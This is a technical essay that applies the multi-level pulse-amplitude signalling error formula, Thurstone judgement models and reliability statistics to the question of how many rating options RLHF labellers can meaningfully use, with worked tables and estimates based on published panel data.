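# How many rating levels a noisy human labeller can convey: the multi-level signalling error formula applied to graded preference labels

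## The rating question and the error formula for multi-level signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Labellers read a model's responses and record how good they find them. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how much people would like the response. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher rewards.

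A team collecting such records has to choose how many options to give the labeller, which could be two (thumbs up and thumbs down), seven, or a slider that runs to a hundred. More options let a labeller report smaller differences in quality. But a labeller's impression of a piece of writing varies, and the closer together the options are, the more often a small variation leads the labeller to pick the wrong one. The choice is also hard to reverse, because the buyer and the data vendor agree on the instructions before collection starts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a smaller vendor contract at about $500,000, with a typical delivery period of six weeks.

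Engineers who send data as voltages face much the same tradeoff and have an exact formula for it. That formula may or may not help a labelling team decide how many options to offer. No published paper appears to apply it to preference labels, so the rating figures below are worked calculations, and only the signalling results are established in textbooks.

### What labellers record

A rating is a score that a labeller gives to a single response. Lambert's example is a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). In a comparison, the labeller sees two responses to the same prompt side by side and says which is better. In a graded comparison, the labeller also says by how much, for instance "slightly better" or "significantly better". A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which has no option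 for a tie because the number of points is even.

Lambert reports that developers mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as side information. But developers can convert ratings into comparisons. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by AI, paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

To get from comparisons to rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a reward r and makes the chance that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 a logistic function of the difference:

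Pr(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible.

The model covers only a choice between two options, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out. It doesn't assign separate probabilities to "slightly better" and "significantly better". Developers who collect grades therefore either discard them, as Anthropic did with the grades from its eight-point scale, or adjust the training objective by hand. A team can end up paying for fine distinctions it doesn't use, which is one more reason to ask beforehand how many distinctions a labeller can convey.

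### Deriving the error rate

Pulse amplitude modulation sends data as pulses, each with one of M fixed amplitudes. ISDN telephone lines used four amplitudes, enough for two bits per pulse, and the 56-kilobit modem was in effect a system with 128, according to the data transmission textbook *Signal Processing and Detection*.

Let the amplitudes, or levels, lie at equal distances between −A and A. The peak amplitude A is then half the distance from the lowest level to the highest. M levels leave M − 1 gaps, so neighbouring levels stand this far apart:

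Δ = 2A / (M − 1)

The sender transmits a level a, and the receiver gets y = a + e, where e is random noise. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The receiver picks the level nearest to y. If all levels are equally likely, no other rule makes fewer mistakes, because smaller errors are more likely than larger ones under a bell curve.

Schniter (2008), in *Error Analysis of Digital Comm*, counts the mistakes level by level. Picking the nearest level amounts to drawing a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbours, Δ/2 from either. Take a level with a neighbour on both sides. The receiver misreads it if e rises above Δ/2 or falls below −Δ/2. Each of these events has a probability equal to the area under one tail of the bell curve, which engineers write with the function

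Q(x) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) dt, integrated from x to infinity.

Q(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable is more than x standard deviations above its mean. Q(0) is 0.5, Q(1) is about 0.16 and Q(2) is about 0.02. A distance of Δ/2 is Δ/(2σ) standard deviations, so each tail has probability Q(Δ/(2σ)). The noise can't fall in both tails at once, so their probabilities add, and an inner level has an error probability of 2Q(Δ/(2σ)).

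The lowest and highest levels have one neighbour each. However far the noise pushes the top level upward, the receiver still reads the top level, so only one tail counts and the error probability is Q(Δ/(2σ)). Averaging over M − 2 inner levels and two end levels gives

P = ((M − 2)/M) · 2Q(Δ/(2σ)) + (2/M) · Q(Δ/(2σ)) = 2(1 − 1/M) · Q(Δ/(2σ))

and putting in the spacing Δ = 2A/(M − 1) gives the formula in terms of peak amplitude:

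P = 2(1 − 1/M) · Q( A / ((M − 1)σ) )

Much software offers the complementary error function erfc and not Q. Since Q(x) = ½ erfc(x/√2), the same formula reads

P = (1 − 1/M) · erfc( A / (√2 · (M − 1)σ) )

More levels or more noise shrink the argument of Q and raise the error rate, while a larger peak amplitude lowers the error rate. As the noise grows without limit relative to the signal, the argument approaches 0, Q approaches one half, and P approaches 1 − 1/M, the error rate of blind guessing.

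The formula depends on the peak amplitude A and the noise σ only through their ratio A/σ, the range-to-noise ratio. It can be used for ratings only because of this, since the quality of a chatbot's answer has no unit.

### From voltages to ratings

For ratings, the M levels are the M options on the form. The amplitude is latent quality, the continuous value that, in the labeller's own judgement, a rating should report. σ is labeller noise, the standard deviation of the random error in the labeller's impression of latent quality. A is half the range of latent quality among the responses the labeller rates. The labeller acts as the receiver, forming a noisy impression and picking the nearest option. A level error occurs when the labeller picks any option other than the correct one.

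The analogy is imperfect in one respect, since a sender transmits exact levels while the quality of a response can fall anywhere, even on the boundary between two options. But Afsharrad and colleagues describe ordinal regression, an established method for ordered answers, in nearly the same terms. Each item has a position on a continuous latent scale, thresholds divide the scale into intervals, and the interval determines the answer. In the version called ordered probit, the noise is Gaussian, as it is on the telephone line.

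### What the formula assumes

A labeller could break any of the assumptions behind the derivation, and they do different amounts of work.

The formula assumes that all levels are equally likely. Its factor 2(1 − 1/M) depends on this assumption, because the two end levels are harder to misread and are sent 2/M of the time. If the sender uses them with a different combined probability p, the factor becomes 2 − p. For seven levels and A/σ = 3, the error rate is 53% with even use and 62% if the end levels are never used. With uneven use, the nearest level is also no longer always the best guess, since a receiver could use the frequencies to favour the common levels.

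The formula assumes equally spaced levels, so one Δ describes every gap. Real systems can differ: *Signal Processing and Detection* notes that most 56-kilobit modems had unequal gaps, because the telephone network's hardware used levels spaced to suit voices. In such systems, the narrow gaps produce most of the errors.

The noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and the same σ at every level and for every choice of A. Doubling A in the formula is therefore valid only if σ does not change.

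The formula also assumes that the receiver knows the correct levels and so puts the boundaries in the right places. With four levels and A/σ = 3, if every boundary sits half a standard deviation too high, the error rate rises from 24% to 28%. A labeller whose standard for a 4 is stricter than the instructions intend makes the same kind of extra errors, which come from the misplaced boundary rather than from random noise.

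The derivation above doesn't require errors to be independent from one signal to the next, although engineers usually assume they are. It concerns one signal at a time, so P would be the same average even if errors came in runs. Independence matters when a receiver combines several signals or a team averages several ratings.

### The case of A/σ = 3

If the whole range is six noise standard deviations wide, so that A/σ = 3, the formula gives the error rates in the third column. The last column counts only readings that miss by two levels or more. Such a miss requires noise larger than 1.5Δ in magnitude, and the same counting argument gives its probability as 2(1 − 2/M) · Q(3A/((M − 1)σ)).

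| Levels (M) | Half the gap, in units of σ | Misread | Misread by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.1% | impossible |
| 3 | 1.50 | 8.9% | under 0.01% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 23.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 36.3% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.50 | 52.9% | 9.5% |
| 11 | 0.30 | 69.5% | 30.1% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 96.6% | 90.9% |

Two levels are nearly free of error. The error rate rises greatly from two levels to four, and by seven the receiver is wrong more often than right. Widening the range to A/σ = 6 lowers the error rate for five levels from 36% to 11%.

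The fourth column shows that at seven levels more than four in five errors are near misses, where the receiver reads a 5 as a 4 or a 6. The third column alone is therefore not a good reason to limit rating forms to three options. Engineers also rely on most errors being near misses. Schniter describes Gray coding, which assigns bit patterns so that neighbouring levels differ in a single bit and a near miss corrupts only that bit. A rating scale has the same property without being designed for it, because reading a 5 as a 6 is a small mistake about quality, but the error rate P counts it as heavily as reading a 5 as a 1.

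A high error rate does not show that the ratings are a worse report of quality, because the noise is the same in every row and only the standard for a correct reading gets stricter. With a hundred levels and A/σ = 3, about half of all readings land ten or more levels from the right one, but ten levels span only 0.6σ, which is less than one step on the seven-level scale. How much information the ratings carry is a separate criterion.

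### How many levels a given error rate allows

A team may prefer to fix the error rate it can live with and solve for M. Because M appears in the formula twice, there is no tidy solution, but the factor 2(1 − 1/M) is always below 2, and replacing it with 2 gives an estimate that errs on the low side. Call the tolerated error rate ε and let z be the number for which Q(z) = ε/2. Then any M up to

M = 1 + (A/σ) / z

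is safe. Round down, then try the next whole numbers in the exact formula until one fails.

With A/σ = 3 and a tolerance of 10%, z is 1.645 and the estimate is 2.8 levels, which rounds down to 2. The exact formula gives an error rate of 8.9% for three levels and 23.8% for four, so three levels meet the tolerance but four do not. A tolerance of 5% allows only two levels, and 25% allows four.

Solving the same formula for A/σ gives the range-to-noise ratio that a scale requires. For 5% errors, three levels need a ratio of about 3.6, five need 7.5, seven need 11.4, eleven need 19.2 and a hundred need about 194. The requirement grows almost in proportion to M − 1, because A/σ and M − 1 enter Q only as a quotient. Doubling M − 1 therefore requires doubling A/σ to keep Q the same, and slightly more to keep P the same, because 1 − 1/M also increases.

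Doubling the amplitude quadruples the power, an increase of about 6 decibels. *Signal Processing and Detection* lists the extra power needed at an error rate of one in a million: 7 decibels to go from two levels to four, 6.3 from four to eight, and 6.0 for each doubling after that. An engineer can supply this power by turning up the transmitter. A labelling team can only pick responses that differ more in quality or try to make its labellers more consistent, and both have limits.

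### Hartley's count

The estimate 1 + (A/σ)/z is a version of a much better-known rule, which textbooks credit to the engineer Ralph Hartley and date to 1928. If a receiver can determine an amplitude only to within ±ΔV volts, each level needs a zone 2ΔV wide to itself. The levels then sit at −A, −A + 2ΔV and so on up to A, and the largest number that the receiver can tell apart is

M = 1 + A/ΔV

The rule's attribution to Hartley is doubtful. Rioul and Magossi (2014), in *On Shannon's Formula and Hartley's Rule*, found that his 1928 paper neither limits amplitude nor mentions noise. They trace the attribution to a 1965 textbook by John Wozencraft and Irwin Jacobs, and the derivation to several engineers who published it independently in 1948. They also show that the rule, often treated as a rough approximation, is exact when the noise is spread evenly between −ΔV and ΔV and A/ΔV is a whole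 number. In that case, 1 + A/ΔV levels can be sent without error, and no other scheme conveys more.

Gaussian noise has no outer limit, so anyone who applies Hartley's count to it has to choose ΔV as some multiple of σ, and that choice sets the accepted error rate. Taking ΔV = zσ gives back the estimate above. With A/σ = 3, taking ΔV = σ gives four levels, but the table shows that the receiver misreads nearly a quarter of the signals. Taking ΔV = 2σ reduces the count to two. A statement that labellers can tell apart five or seven grades of quality therefore means little without an error rate.

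### What Shannon added

Claude Shannon began from a similar count in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* (1949). He estimated that a receiver can distinguish K·√((S + N)/N) amplitudes "reasonably well", where S is the average signal power, N = σ² is the noise power and K is a constant near 1 that depends on how strictly one interprets "reasonably well". For amplitudes spread evenly over the range, S is A²/3, so A/σ = 3 gives 2K levels, while Hartley's count with ΔV = σ gives 4. The difference is another sign that such counts are approximate.

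Shannon then pointed out that the count is based on a false assumption, that two signals can be told apart only if they differ by more than the noise at some moment. Two long signals that differ only slightly at each moment are easy to tell apart if the difference lasts, because every sample adds a little evidence.

Simple repetition shows the effect. With four levels at A/σ = 3, the receiver misreads 24% of signals. If the sender transmits each level four times and the receiver averages, the noise in the average has half the standard deviation and the error rate falls to 3.4%. Sixteen repetitions bring it to about 0.005%. Independence does matter here, since errors that all go the same way do not average out. Repetition also slows transmission. Sixteen repetitions carry data at a sixteenth of the rate, and pushing the error rate towards zero this way pushes the data rate towards zero too.

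Shannon proved that this penalty is avoidable, though he wrote that one would expect any method to incur it. The sender assigns each long string of bits its own waveform, and the receiver waits for the complete waveform before picking the nearest one on its list. With suitable waveforms, the sender can transmit at any rate below ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per sample with as few errors as desired. No method can do this above that rate. The receiver never has to decide on the amplitudes one by one, which might well lead it to misread most of them. This kind of coding adds delay and complexity, but it could save about 8 decibels of power, roughly a factor of six, compared with sending uncoded pulses.

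A labeller who reads forty responses rates each one separately and does not encode a single message across all forty. A team can still add repetition by having several labellers rate the same response and averaging their ratings. Training a reward model on thousands of ratings has a similar effect across responses that resemble one another. Both methods depend on the errors being at least partly independent. If they are, a seven-option scale on which labellers miss the correct option half the time can still yield a good estimate of quality, so the 53% in the table is not by itself a reason to go back to thumbs up and thumbs down.

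## Measuring a labeller's noise and counting the levels

To apply the error formula, a labelling team needs the range-to-noise ratio A/σ. An engineer can measure a voltage and its noise with instruments, but no instrument can measure a labeller's impression of an essay. Psychologists faced this problem in the 1920s, so they had people judge the same things repeatedly and estimated the noise from the disagreements. Their model of judgement is very close to the model of the telephone line, but it differs in one respect that makes short scales much less accurate than the signalling formula suggests.

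### Thresholds inside the labeller's head

Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, noted that an observer who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes varies around a most common value. That value is the latent quality in the rating model, and the standard deviation of the impressions, which Thurstone called the "discriminal dispersion", is the labeller noise σ.

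Thurstone defined the scale of excellence as the spacing of specimens that makes the impressions of any one specimen normally distributed, rather than simply assuming that they are. A spacing that works for one specimen might not work for another, and he proposed checking whether it does.

A rating also requires a rule for turning an impression into an option. *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (Kornbrot, 1978) describes a rule in which the judge divides the scale into m regions with m − 1 internal criteria, or thresholds, and picks the option for the region in which the impression falls. The thresholds serve the same purpose as the receiver on a telephone line, except that the judge who receives the noisy impression also sets the thresholds.

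The thresholds can drift as well. A labeller who has just read ten bad answers may give a 4 more readily than usual. Kornbrot points out that no rating experiment can separate drifting thresholds from varying impressions, since only the difference between impression and threshold affects the answer. A team's estimate of σ therefore includes both kinds of variation. In Kornbrot's own experiment, two undergraduates sorted eight tones into eight loudness categories. Their answers did not depart significantly from a Thurstone model but departed substantially from a rival one. This is weak evidence about how people rate chatbot answers, but few other models are as easy to use.

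Ordered probit is the statistical version of the same idea. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) sets the standard deviation of the noise to 1 and expresses every threshold in that unit. For example, if two neighbouring thresholds lie at −1 and 1, a person whose opinion is at 0 picks the option between them 68% of the time.

### Only the ratio can be estimated

We can set σ to 1 without loss of generality, because ratings contain no information about its absolute size. If all the latent qualities, the thresholds and the noise became ten times as large, every labeller would still pick the same options with the same probabilities. We can therefore estimate the range of quality in units of σ from ratings, but not A or σ separately. The error formula depends only on the ratio A/σ.

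For the same reason, the numbers printed on a form are not an amplitude. If a team relabels a 0–5 slider as 0–100, a labeller's scores that used to vary by half a point will vary by ten points. The range and the noise both grow by a factor of 20, so A/σ does not change. Raising a transmitter's amplitude by the same factor would increase A/σ by 26 decibels, because the noise on the line would not change.

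The printed numbers may also be unevenly spaced in the labeller's mind. Bürkner and Vuorre give the example of a respondent for whom "completely disagree" and "moderately disagree" are nearly the same answer, while "moderately disagree" and "moderately agree" are far apart. Lopez (1996), in *Communication Validity and Rating Scales*, analysed teachers' answers to 19 items about reading instruction on a four-point scale with labels only at its ends. Merging options 1 and 2 improved almost every statistic, and Lopez concluded that the teachers distinguished only three levels of emphasis.

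### Comparisons contain two impressions

When a labeller says which of two responses is better, the labeller's impressions of both vary. If they vary independently, each with standard deviation σ, their variances add, and the difference has standard deviation √2·σ. The √2 is the factor 1.4142 in the simplest case of Thurstone's law. If the responses differ in quality by one σ, the labeller prefers the better one 76% of the time. If only one impression varied, the figure would be 84%.

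A labeller's errors on two responses may not be independent when the responses are side by side. Thurstone considered an observer in a generous mood, who sees a little more merit than usual in both specimens, an error that cancels in the comparison. He also considered contrast, where one unusually fine specimen makes the other look worse, which exaggerates the difference. If the two errors have correlation ρ, the noise in the difference is σ·√(2(1 − ρ)), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from σ√2 to σ. Thurstone thought it safe to assume zero correlation for complex material such as handwriting. A team can check whether that holds for model responses by having the same labellers both rate and compare the same responses.

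### Some responses always lie near a threshold

On a telephone line, the receiver makes a mistake only when the noise exceeds half the gap between adjacent levels. Graded responses have no such guaranteed margin, because their quality can fall between levels. Some fall on the border between thumbs up and thumbs down, and for these the labeller is equally likely to choose either, however small the noise is.

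The resulting error rate is easy to calculate. Take one threshold and a response at distance d from it. The labeller puts the response on the wrong side with probability Q(d/σ). If quality is spread evenly between −A and A, the share of responses per unit of the scale is 1/(2A). Adding up the errors on both sides of the threshold gives

(1/(2A)) · 2 · ∫ Q(d/σ) dd = σ / (√(2π) · A) ≈ 0.4 · σ/A

with the integral running from zero to infinity. (Strictly it should stop at the ends of the range, but beyond two or three σ there is almost nothing left to add.) Each threshold thus contributes about 0.4·σ/A to the error rate. At A/σ = 3, a rating with two options is wrong about 13% of the time. The signalling formula gave 0.1% for two levels.

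With more options the contributions overlap, since a large error can carry a response across two thresholds and the simple rule counts it twice. If M options divide the range equally, each is w = 2A/(Mσ) noise standard deviations wide, and the exact error rate is

P = (M − 1) · (σ/A) · [ w·Q(w) + (1 − exp(−w²/2)) / √(2π) ]

The next table compares it with the signalling formula at A/σ = 3.

| Options (M) | Exact levels misread | Ratings wrong, quality spread evenly |
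|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 26.0% |
| 4 | 23.8% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| 7 | 52.9% | 58.1% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 71.6% |

The two columns differ widely for short scales but are nearly equal at eleven options, because where a response lies within an option hardly matters once the option is much narrower than the noise. The signalling formula is therefore reasonably accurate only for long scales. The best argument for thumbs up and thumbs down was that the formula made two options look almost free of error, and that argument fails because the formula is inaccurate for such a short scale.

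Reducing the noise also lowers the error rate less for ratings than for signals on a telephone line. Doubling A/σ from 3 to 6 cuts the error rate of a two-level signal from about one in a thousand to one in a billion, but that of a two-option rating only from 13% to 7%. An error rate of 1% requires a ratio of 2.3 for the signal and 40 for the rating. The signal's error rate falls roughly exponentially with the square of A/σ, whereas the rating's falls only in proportion to σ/A, because a better labeller narrows the range around the threshold where ratings are doubtful but never eliminates it.

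Most of these errors are cheap, though. The average response on the wrong side of a threshold lies only about 0.6σ away from it.

A comparison also has a threshold, at a difference of zero, and small differences are the most common when a team pairs responses at random. If quality is evenly spread and the labeller's impressions are independent, the labeller picks the worse response in σ/(√π·A) − σ²/(4A²) of pairs. At A/σ = 3 that is 16%, slightly more than the error rate for a two-option rating.

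### Splitting the variance

To measure A/σ, a team needs a pilot in which several labellers rate the same responses and each rates some of them twice. The scale should be fine enough that rounding adds little noise. The responses have to resemble those in the real job, because A is a property of the responses, not the labellers. Wright (1996), in *Reliability and Separation*, quotes J. P. Guilford's warning that reliability belongs to an instrument applied to a certain population under certain conditions. A pilot that mixes brilliant answers with gibberish will give a high A/σ that doesn't carry over to choosing between two good answers.

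The usual model, which *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, writes each rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + item effect + labeller effect + residual

The item effect is how much better than average the response is, and the labeller effect is how generous the labeller is in general. Analysis of variance estimates how much each part varies. For example, if k labellers each rate every item, the variance of the items' average ratings equals the item variance plus 1/k of the residual variance, so subtracting 1/k of the residual variance gives the item variance.

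The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), or reliability, is the item variance as a share of the total variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on ratings of language learners' responses, found an item variance of 0.871, a rater variance of 0.145 and a residual variance of 0.391 in its human ratings. It reports a reliability of 0.69 for a single rater, which is 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) and leaves out the rater variance. Including the rater variance in the denominator would lower the reliability to 0.62.

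Both versions are common, and the right one depends on how the ratings are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* describes two raters who order a set of faces identically, though one gives higher scores throughout. They have perfect consistency but imperfect absolute agreement. A team can ignore this difference in generosity if it only compares ratings from the same labeller or subtracts each labeller's average, but it has to count the difference as noise if it pools the raw scores.

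The residual still combines random error with stable taste, such as one labeller's liking for bullet points. When a labeller rates the same response twice, taste and generosity cancel in the difference between the two scores and only random error remains, so half the average squared difference estimates σ². Fifty repeated items estimate σ to within about 10%, and 200 to within about 5%, if the errors are Gaussian and the labeller doesn't remember the first score.

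The distinction matters more when stable taste makes up more of the residual variance. If half of the tutorial's residual variance of 0.391 were stable taste, a labeller's own scores would have a reliability of 0.85, counting taste as part of what the labeller is reporting, compared with 0.69 across labellers. A developer who wants a reward model of one person's preferences should use the higher figure. Most reward models are meant to predict people in general, so they should use the ICC across labellers, which treats private taste as noise. Errors that all labellers make in the same direction inflate this ICC because they look like differences between items.

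### What repeated judgements have shown so far

Few preference datasets allow the second half of this procedure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that the most widely used ones rarely ask the same person to rate the same output twice, and recommend repeating at least a small subset. They found some accidental repeats in PRISM, which uses a 100-point scale. One labeller rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

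In their 44 cases of identical content, the two ratings differ by 35 points on average, but this is not a usable estimate of σ because they kept only pairs at least 15 points apart. They also dispute that all such variation is noise around a stable value. They argue that a labeller may have no preference at all about a routine greeting, in which case there is no latent quality for the rating to measure.

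*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small planned retest. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases overall, in 74% of those they had first rated "much better", and in 59% of those they had rated "slightly better". The researchers then dropped the "slightly better" judgements from the data for their reward model.

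If all pairs were equally hard and the two sessions independent, a labeller who picks the better response with probability p would agree with themselves with probability p² + (1 − p)². By this rough conversion, 68% agreement corresponds to p = 80%. With noise of √2·σ in the difference, the two responses would typically lie about 1.2σ apart. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the study counted a tie in the second session as a disagreement.

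### From reliability to A/σ and bits

If latent quality has variance S and the noise has variance σ², the reliability of a single rating is r = S/(S + σ²), and therefore S/σ² = r/(1 − r). Quality spread evenly from −A to A has a variance of A²/3. Putting this in gives

A/σ = √3 · √( r/(1 − r) )

The ratio of 3 in the tables corresponds to a reliability of 0.75. A reliability of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.7, and 0.9 gives 5.2.

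Reliability also yields the information transmitted, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about quality that comes from seeing the rating. One bit is what an error-free answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides. If quality follows a bell curve and the labeller reports the impression without rounding it, the information is

½ · log₂(1 + S/σ²) = ½ · log₂( 1/(1 − r) ) bits

The left side is the expression in Shannon's limit. A reliability of 0.75 gives exactly one bit. This is an upper bound, since evenly spread quality with the same variance gives slightly less, as does any rating form with a limited number of options.

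Studies often report the reliability of an average over k raters, which is much higher than that of one. Averaging divides the noise variance by k, provided the errors are independent, so it multiplies r/(1 − r) by k. Solving for the reliability of the average gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

*How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports the ICC for a single rater and for the average of three raters who scored chatbots' medical answers. The ICC for overall quality was 0.52 for a single rater and 0.77 for the average. For relevance, the values were 0.15 and 0.35. In both cases, if r is the ICC, r/(1 − r) is about three times as large for the average as for a single rater.

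The same study shows how imprecise such estimates are. Its 95% confidence interval for one rater's ICC on quality runs from 0.37 to 0.65, which puts A/σ between 1.3 and 2.4. If those two values would lead to different choices of scale, a larger pilot is needed.

### Counting distinct strata

Test designers have their own way to turn reliability into a number of levels. It comes from Rasch measurement, a family of models that places people and test items on a common scale. The starting point is the separation index G, the standard deviation of the true values divided by that of the errors:

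G = √( r/(1 − r) )

This is A/σ without the factor √3. Wright and Masters (2002), in *Number of Person or Item Strata*, define two levels as statistically distinct if their centres lie three standard errors apart. The difference between two measurements has a standard error √2 times that of one, so it must exceed 1.96·√2 = 2.77 standard errors of a single measurement to be significant at the 5% level, and they round this up to 3.

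They take the useful range to be two true standard deviations on either side of the mean and place the outermost centres one standard error inside it. In units of the standard error, the distance between the outermost centres is then 4G − 2. Dividing by 3 gives the number of gaps, and adding 1 gives the number of levels, or strata:

H = (4G + 1)/3

This is Hartley's count with levels 3σ apart instead of 2ΔV. Any such count implies an error rate. With exact levels 3σ apart, a receiver would misread 7% of signals if there were two levels and 9% if there were three.

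A reliability of 0.8 gives G = 2 and three strata, and 0.9 gives G = 3 and 4.3 strata. The strata formula treats very high and very low values as real extremes. If they are more likely to be accidents of measurement, Wright and Masters advise using G itself as the more cautious count. *Reliability and separation of measures*, in the documentation for the Rasch analysis program Winsteps, gives ranges that cover both counts: three or four levels at a reliability of 0.9, two or three at 0.8, and one or two at 0.5.

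H is the number of groups of responses, or strata, that a reader of the ratings could tell apart with some confidence from one rating each. It isn't the number of options a team should print, because two responses in the same stratum may still get different scores, and those scores favour the better response more often than not.

### Twelve students, three ranges

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, collected data that suit these conversions unusually well. Twelve graduate students each rated 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The tasks ranged from judging whether two sentences mean the same to scoring summaries and open-ended chatbot answers. Every student rated every item three times, on ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, in sessions about a week or more apart and with the items in a new random order. Students could give fractions on all three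 ranges, so the study varied the printed numbers but not, strictly, the number of options.

The human panel's ICC was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. Li and colleagues rightly describe such panels as highly reliable, but these values are for the average of twelve people's ratings. A labelling team that collects one rating per response needs the ICC for a single rater.

The tables in the paper call the figure the human ICC, and the results by gender show that it refers to the average. The ICC was lower for the six-person panels of men and women, whereas a single-rater ICC would not be expected to fall when the panel was halved. If 0.957 is the reliability of a twelve-person average, Spearman–Brown predicts 0.918 for a panel of six. The men's panel had 0.904 and the women's 0.933, with a mean of 0.919. The predictions for the other two ranges, 0.889 and 0.910, are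 also within 0.005 of the means.

In the following table, the panel values come from Li and colleagues, and the other columns apply the conversions above.

| Items and range | Panel of 12 (ICC) | One rater (ICC) | A/σ | Bits per rating | Strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items, 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.65 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| All items, 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.57 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| All items, 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
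| Sentence similarity, 0–5 | 0.978 | 0.79 | 3.3 | 1.12 | 2.9 |
| Summaries, 0–5 | 0.930 | 0.53 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Open-ended answers (MT-Bench), 0–5 | 0.899 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

One student's rating on the 0–5 range carries about three quarters of a bit, less than an error-free thumbs up or down would. For items from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chatbot questions and the closest of the six to ordinary RLHF work, it carries 0.4 bits. The average rating of all twelve students carries 2.3 bits for all items and gives 6.6 strata.

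The pooled row makes the labellers look more reliable than they are, because it mixes tasks whose average scores may differ, which widens the range of quality. A team that rates chatbot answers should start from an A/σ of about 1.5. At that ratio, if quality is evenly spread, a single labeller would get about 25% of two-option ratings and 62% of five-option ratings wrong, judged against the average labeller's opinion. The ICCs measure absolute agreement, so they count differences in generosity and personal taste as noise. Li and colleagues didn't repeat any item within a range, so their figures can't show how much of the noise is a student's own inconsistency.

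If the printed numbers were mere labels, all three ranges would have given the same reliability, and they nearly did. The differences don't follow the size of the range, since 0–100 did almost as well as 0–5 and only 0–10 fell behind. Nearly all of that drop comes from the six men, whose panel's reliability fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the women's went from 0.933 to 0.932. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and one or two people could easily cause a change confined to half of a twelve-person panel, so this is weak evidence that a 0–10 range makes ratings less reliable.

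Li and colleagues were mainly interested in language models as judges. They had six models rate the same items and compared the models' average with the students' average. The ICC between the two was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, so agreement was strongest on 0–5. They don't recommend that range for every task, because the best one can depend on the benchmark. On the MT-Bench items, the values were 0.517, 0.570 and 0.470, so agreement was strongest on 0–10, the range with the weakest agreement overall. Agreement between people and models also differs from labeller noise, because it can be low when the students agree perfectly among themselves but the models apply another standard.

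The students were volunteers, and Li and colleagues caution that they don't represent the people who produce most large annotation datasets. Paid labellers who rate hundreds of responses a week might be noisier from fatigue or more consistent from practice. Each benchmark had 25 items, so the MT-Bench ratio of 1.5 is good enough to plan a pilot, but the pilot is still needed.

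## Choosing how many options to offer

The team can measure its range-to-noise ratio in a pilot. The ratio may be about 1.5 for chatbot answers and 3 for easier material. The best number of options for a given ratio depends on how the team judges a scale. Longer scales transmit more information but have a higher level error rate. They also improve precision, meaning how small the error in estimated quality becomes as ratings accumulate, though these gains shrink quickly as the scale grows. Precision is the most useful criterion for a team that fits a reward model to thousands of ratings, because the team never acts on a single rating.

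### Why finer options can't lose information

Suppose a labeller rates responses from 1 to 4, and the team then merges 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. If the labeller would have the same impressions when using a thumbs-up-or-down form, and would separate down from up at the boundary between 2 and 3, the merged data are what that form would have produced. The four-option data are therefore at least as informative as the two-option data. This follows from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe.

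Merging rating levels usually loses some information. Suppose a labeller whose noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ rates responses from 1 to 4, with thresholds at −1.5σ, 0 and 1.5σ. A response of quality 2σ gets a 4 in 69% of cases and a 3 in 29%, while a response of quality σ gets a 4 in 31% and a 3 in 53%. A 4 is therefore evidence that a response is the better of the two, and a 3 is evidence that it is the worse. If 3 and 4 are merged into a thumbs up, the better response gets one 98% of the time and the worse one 84% of the time, so a thumbs up does little to distinguish them.

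At A/σ = 3, with quality spread evenly, merging levels lowers the level error rate from 37% to 13%, but only because confusing a 3 with a 4 no longer counts as an error.

Precision follows the same rule. Stoica, Shang and Cheng (2022) proved in *The Cramér-Rao Bound for Signal Parameter Estimation from Quantized Data* that splitting an interval never worsens the best achievable estimate of a signal. Their proof also shows that a split adds nothing when both halves point to the same estimate. If labellers use 1 and 2 interchangeably, offering both leaves the precision unchanged.

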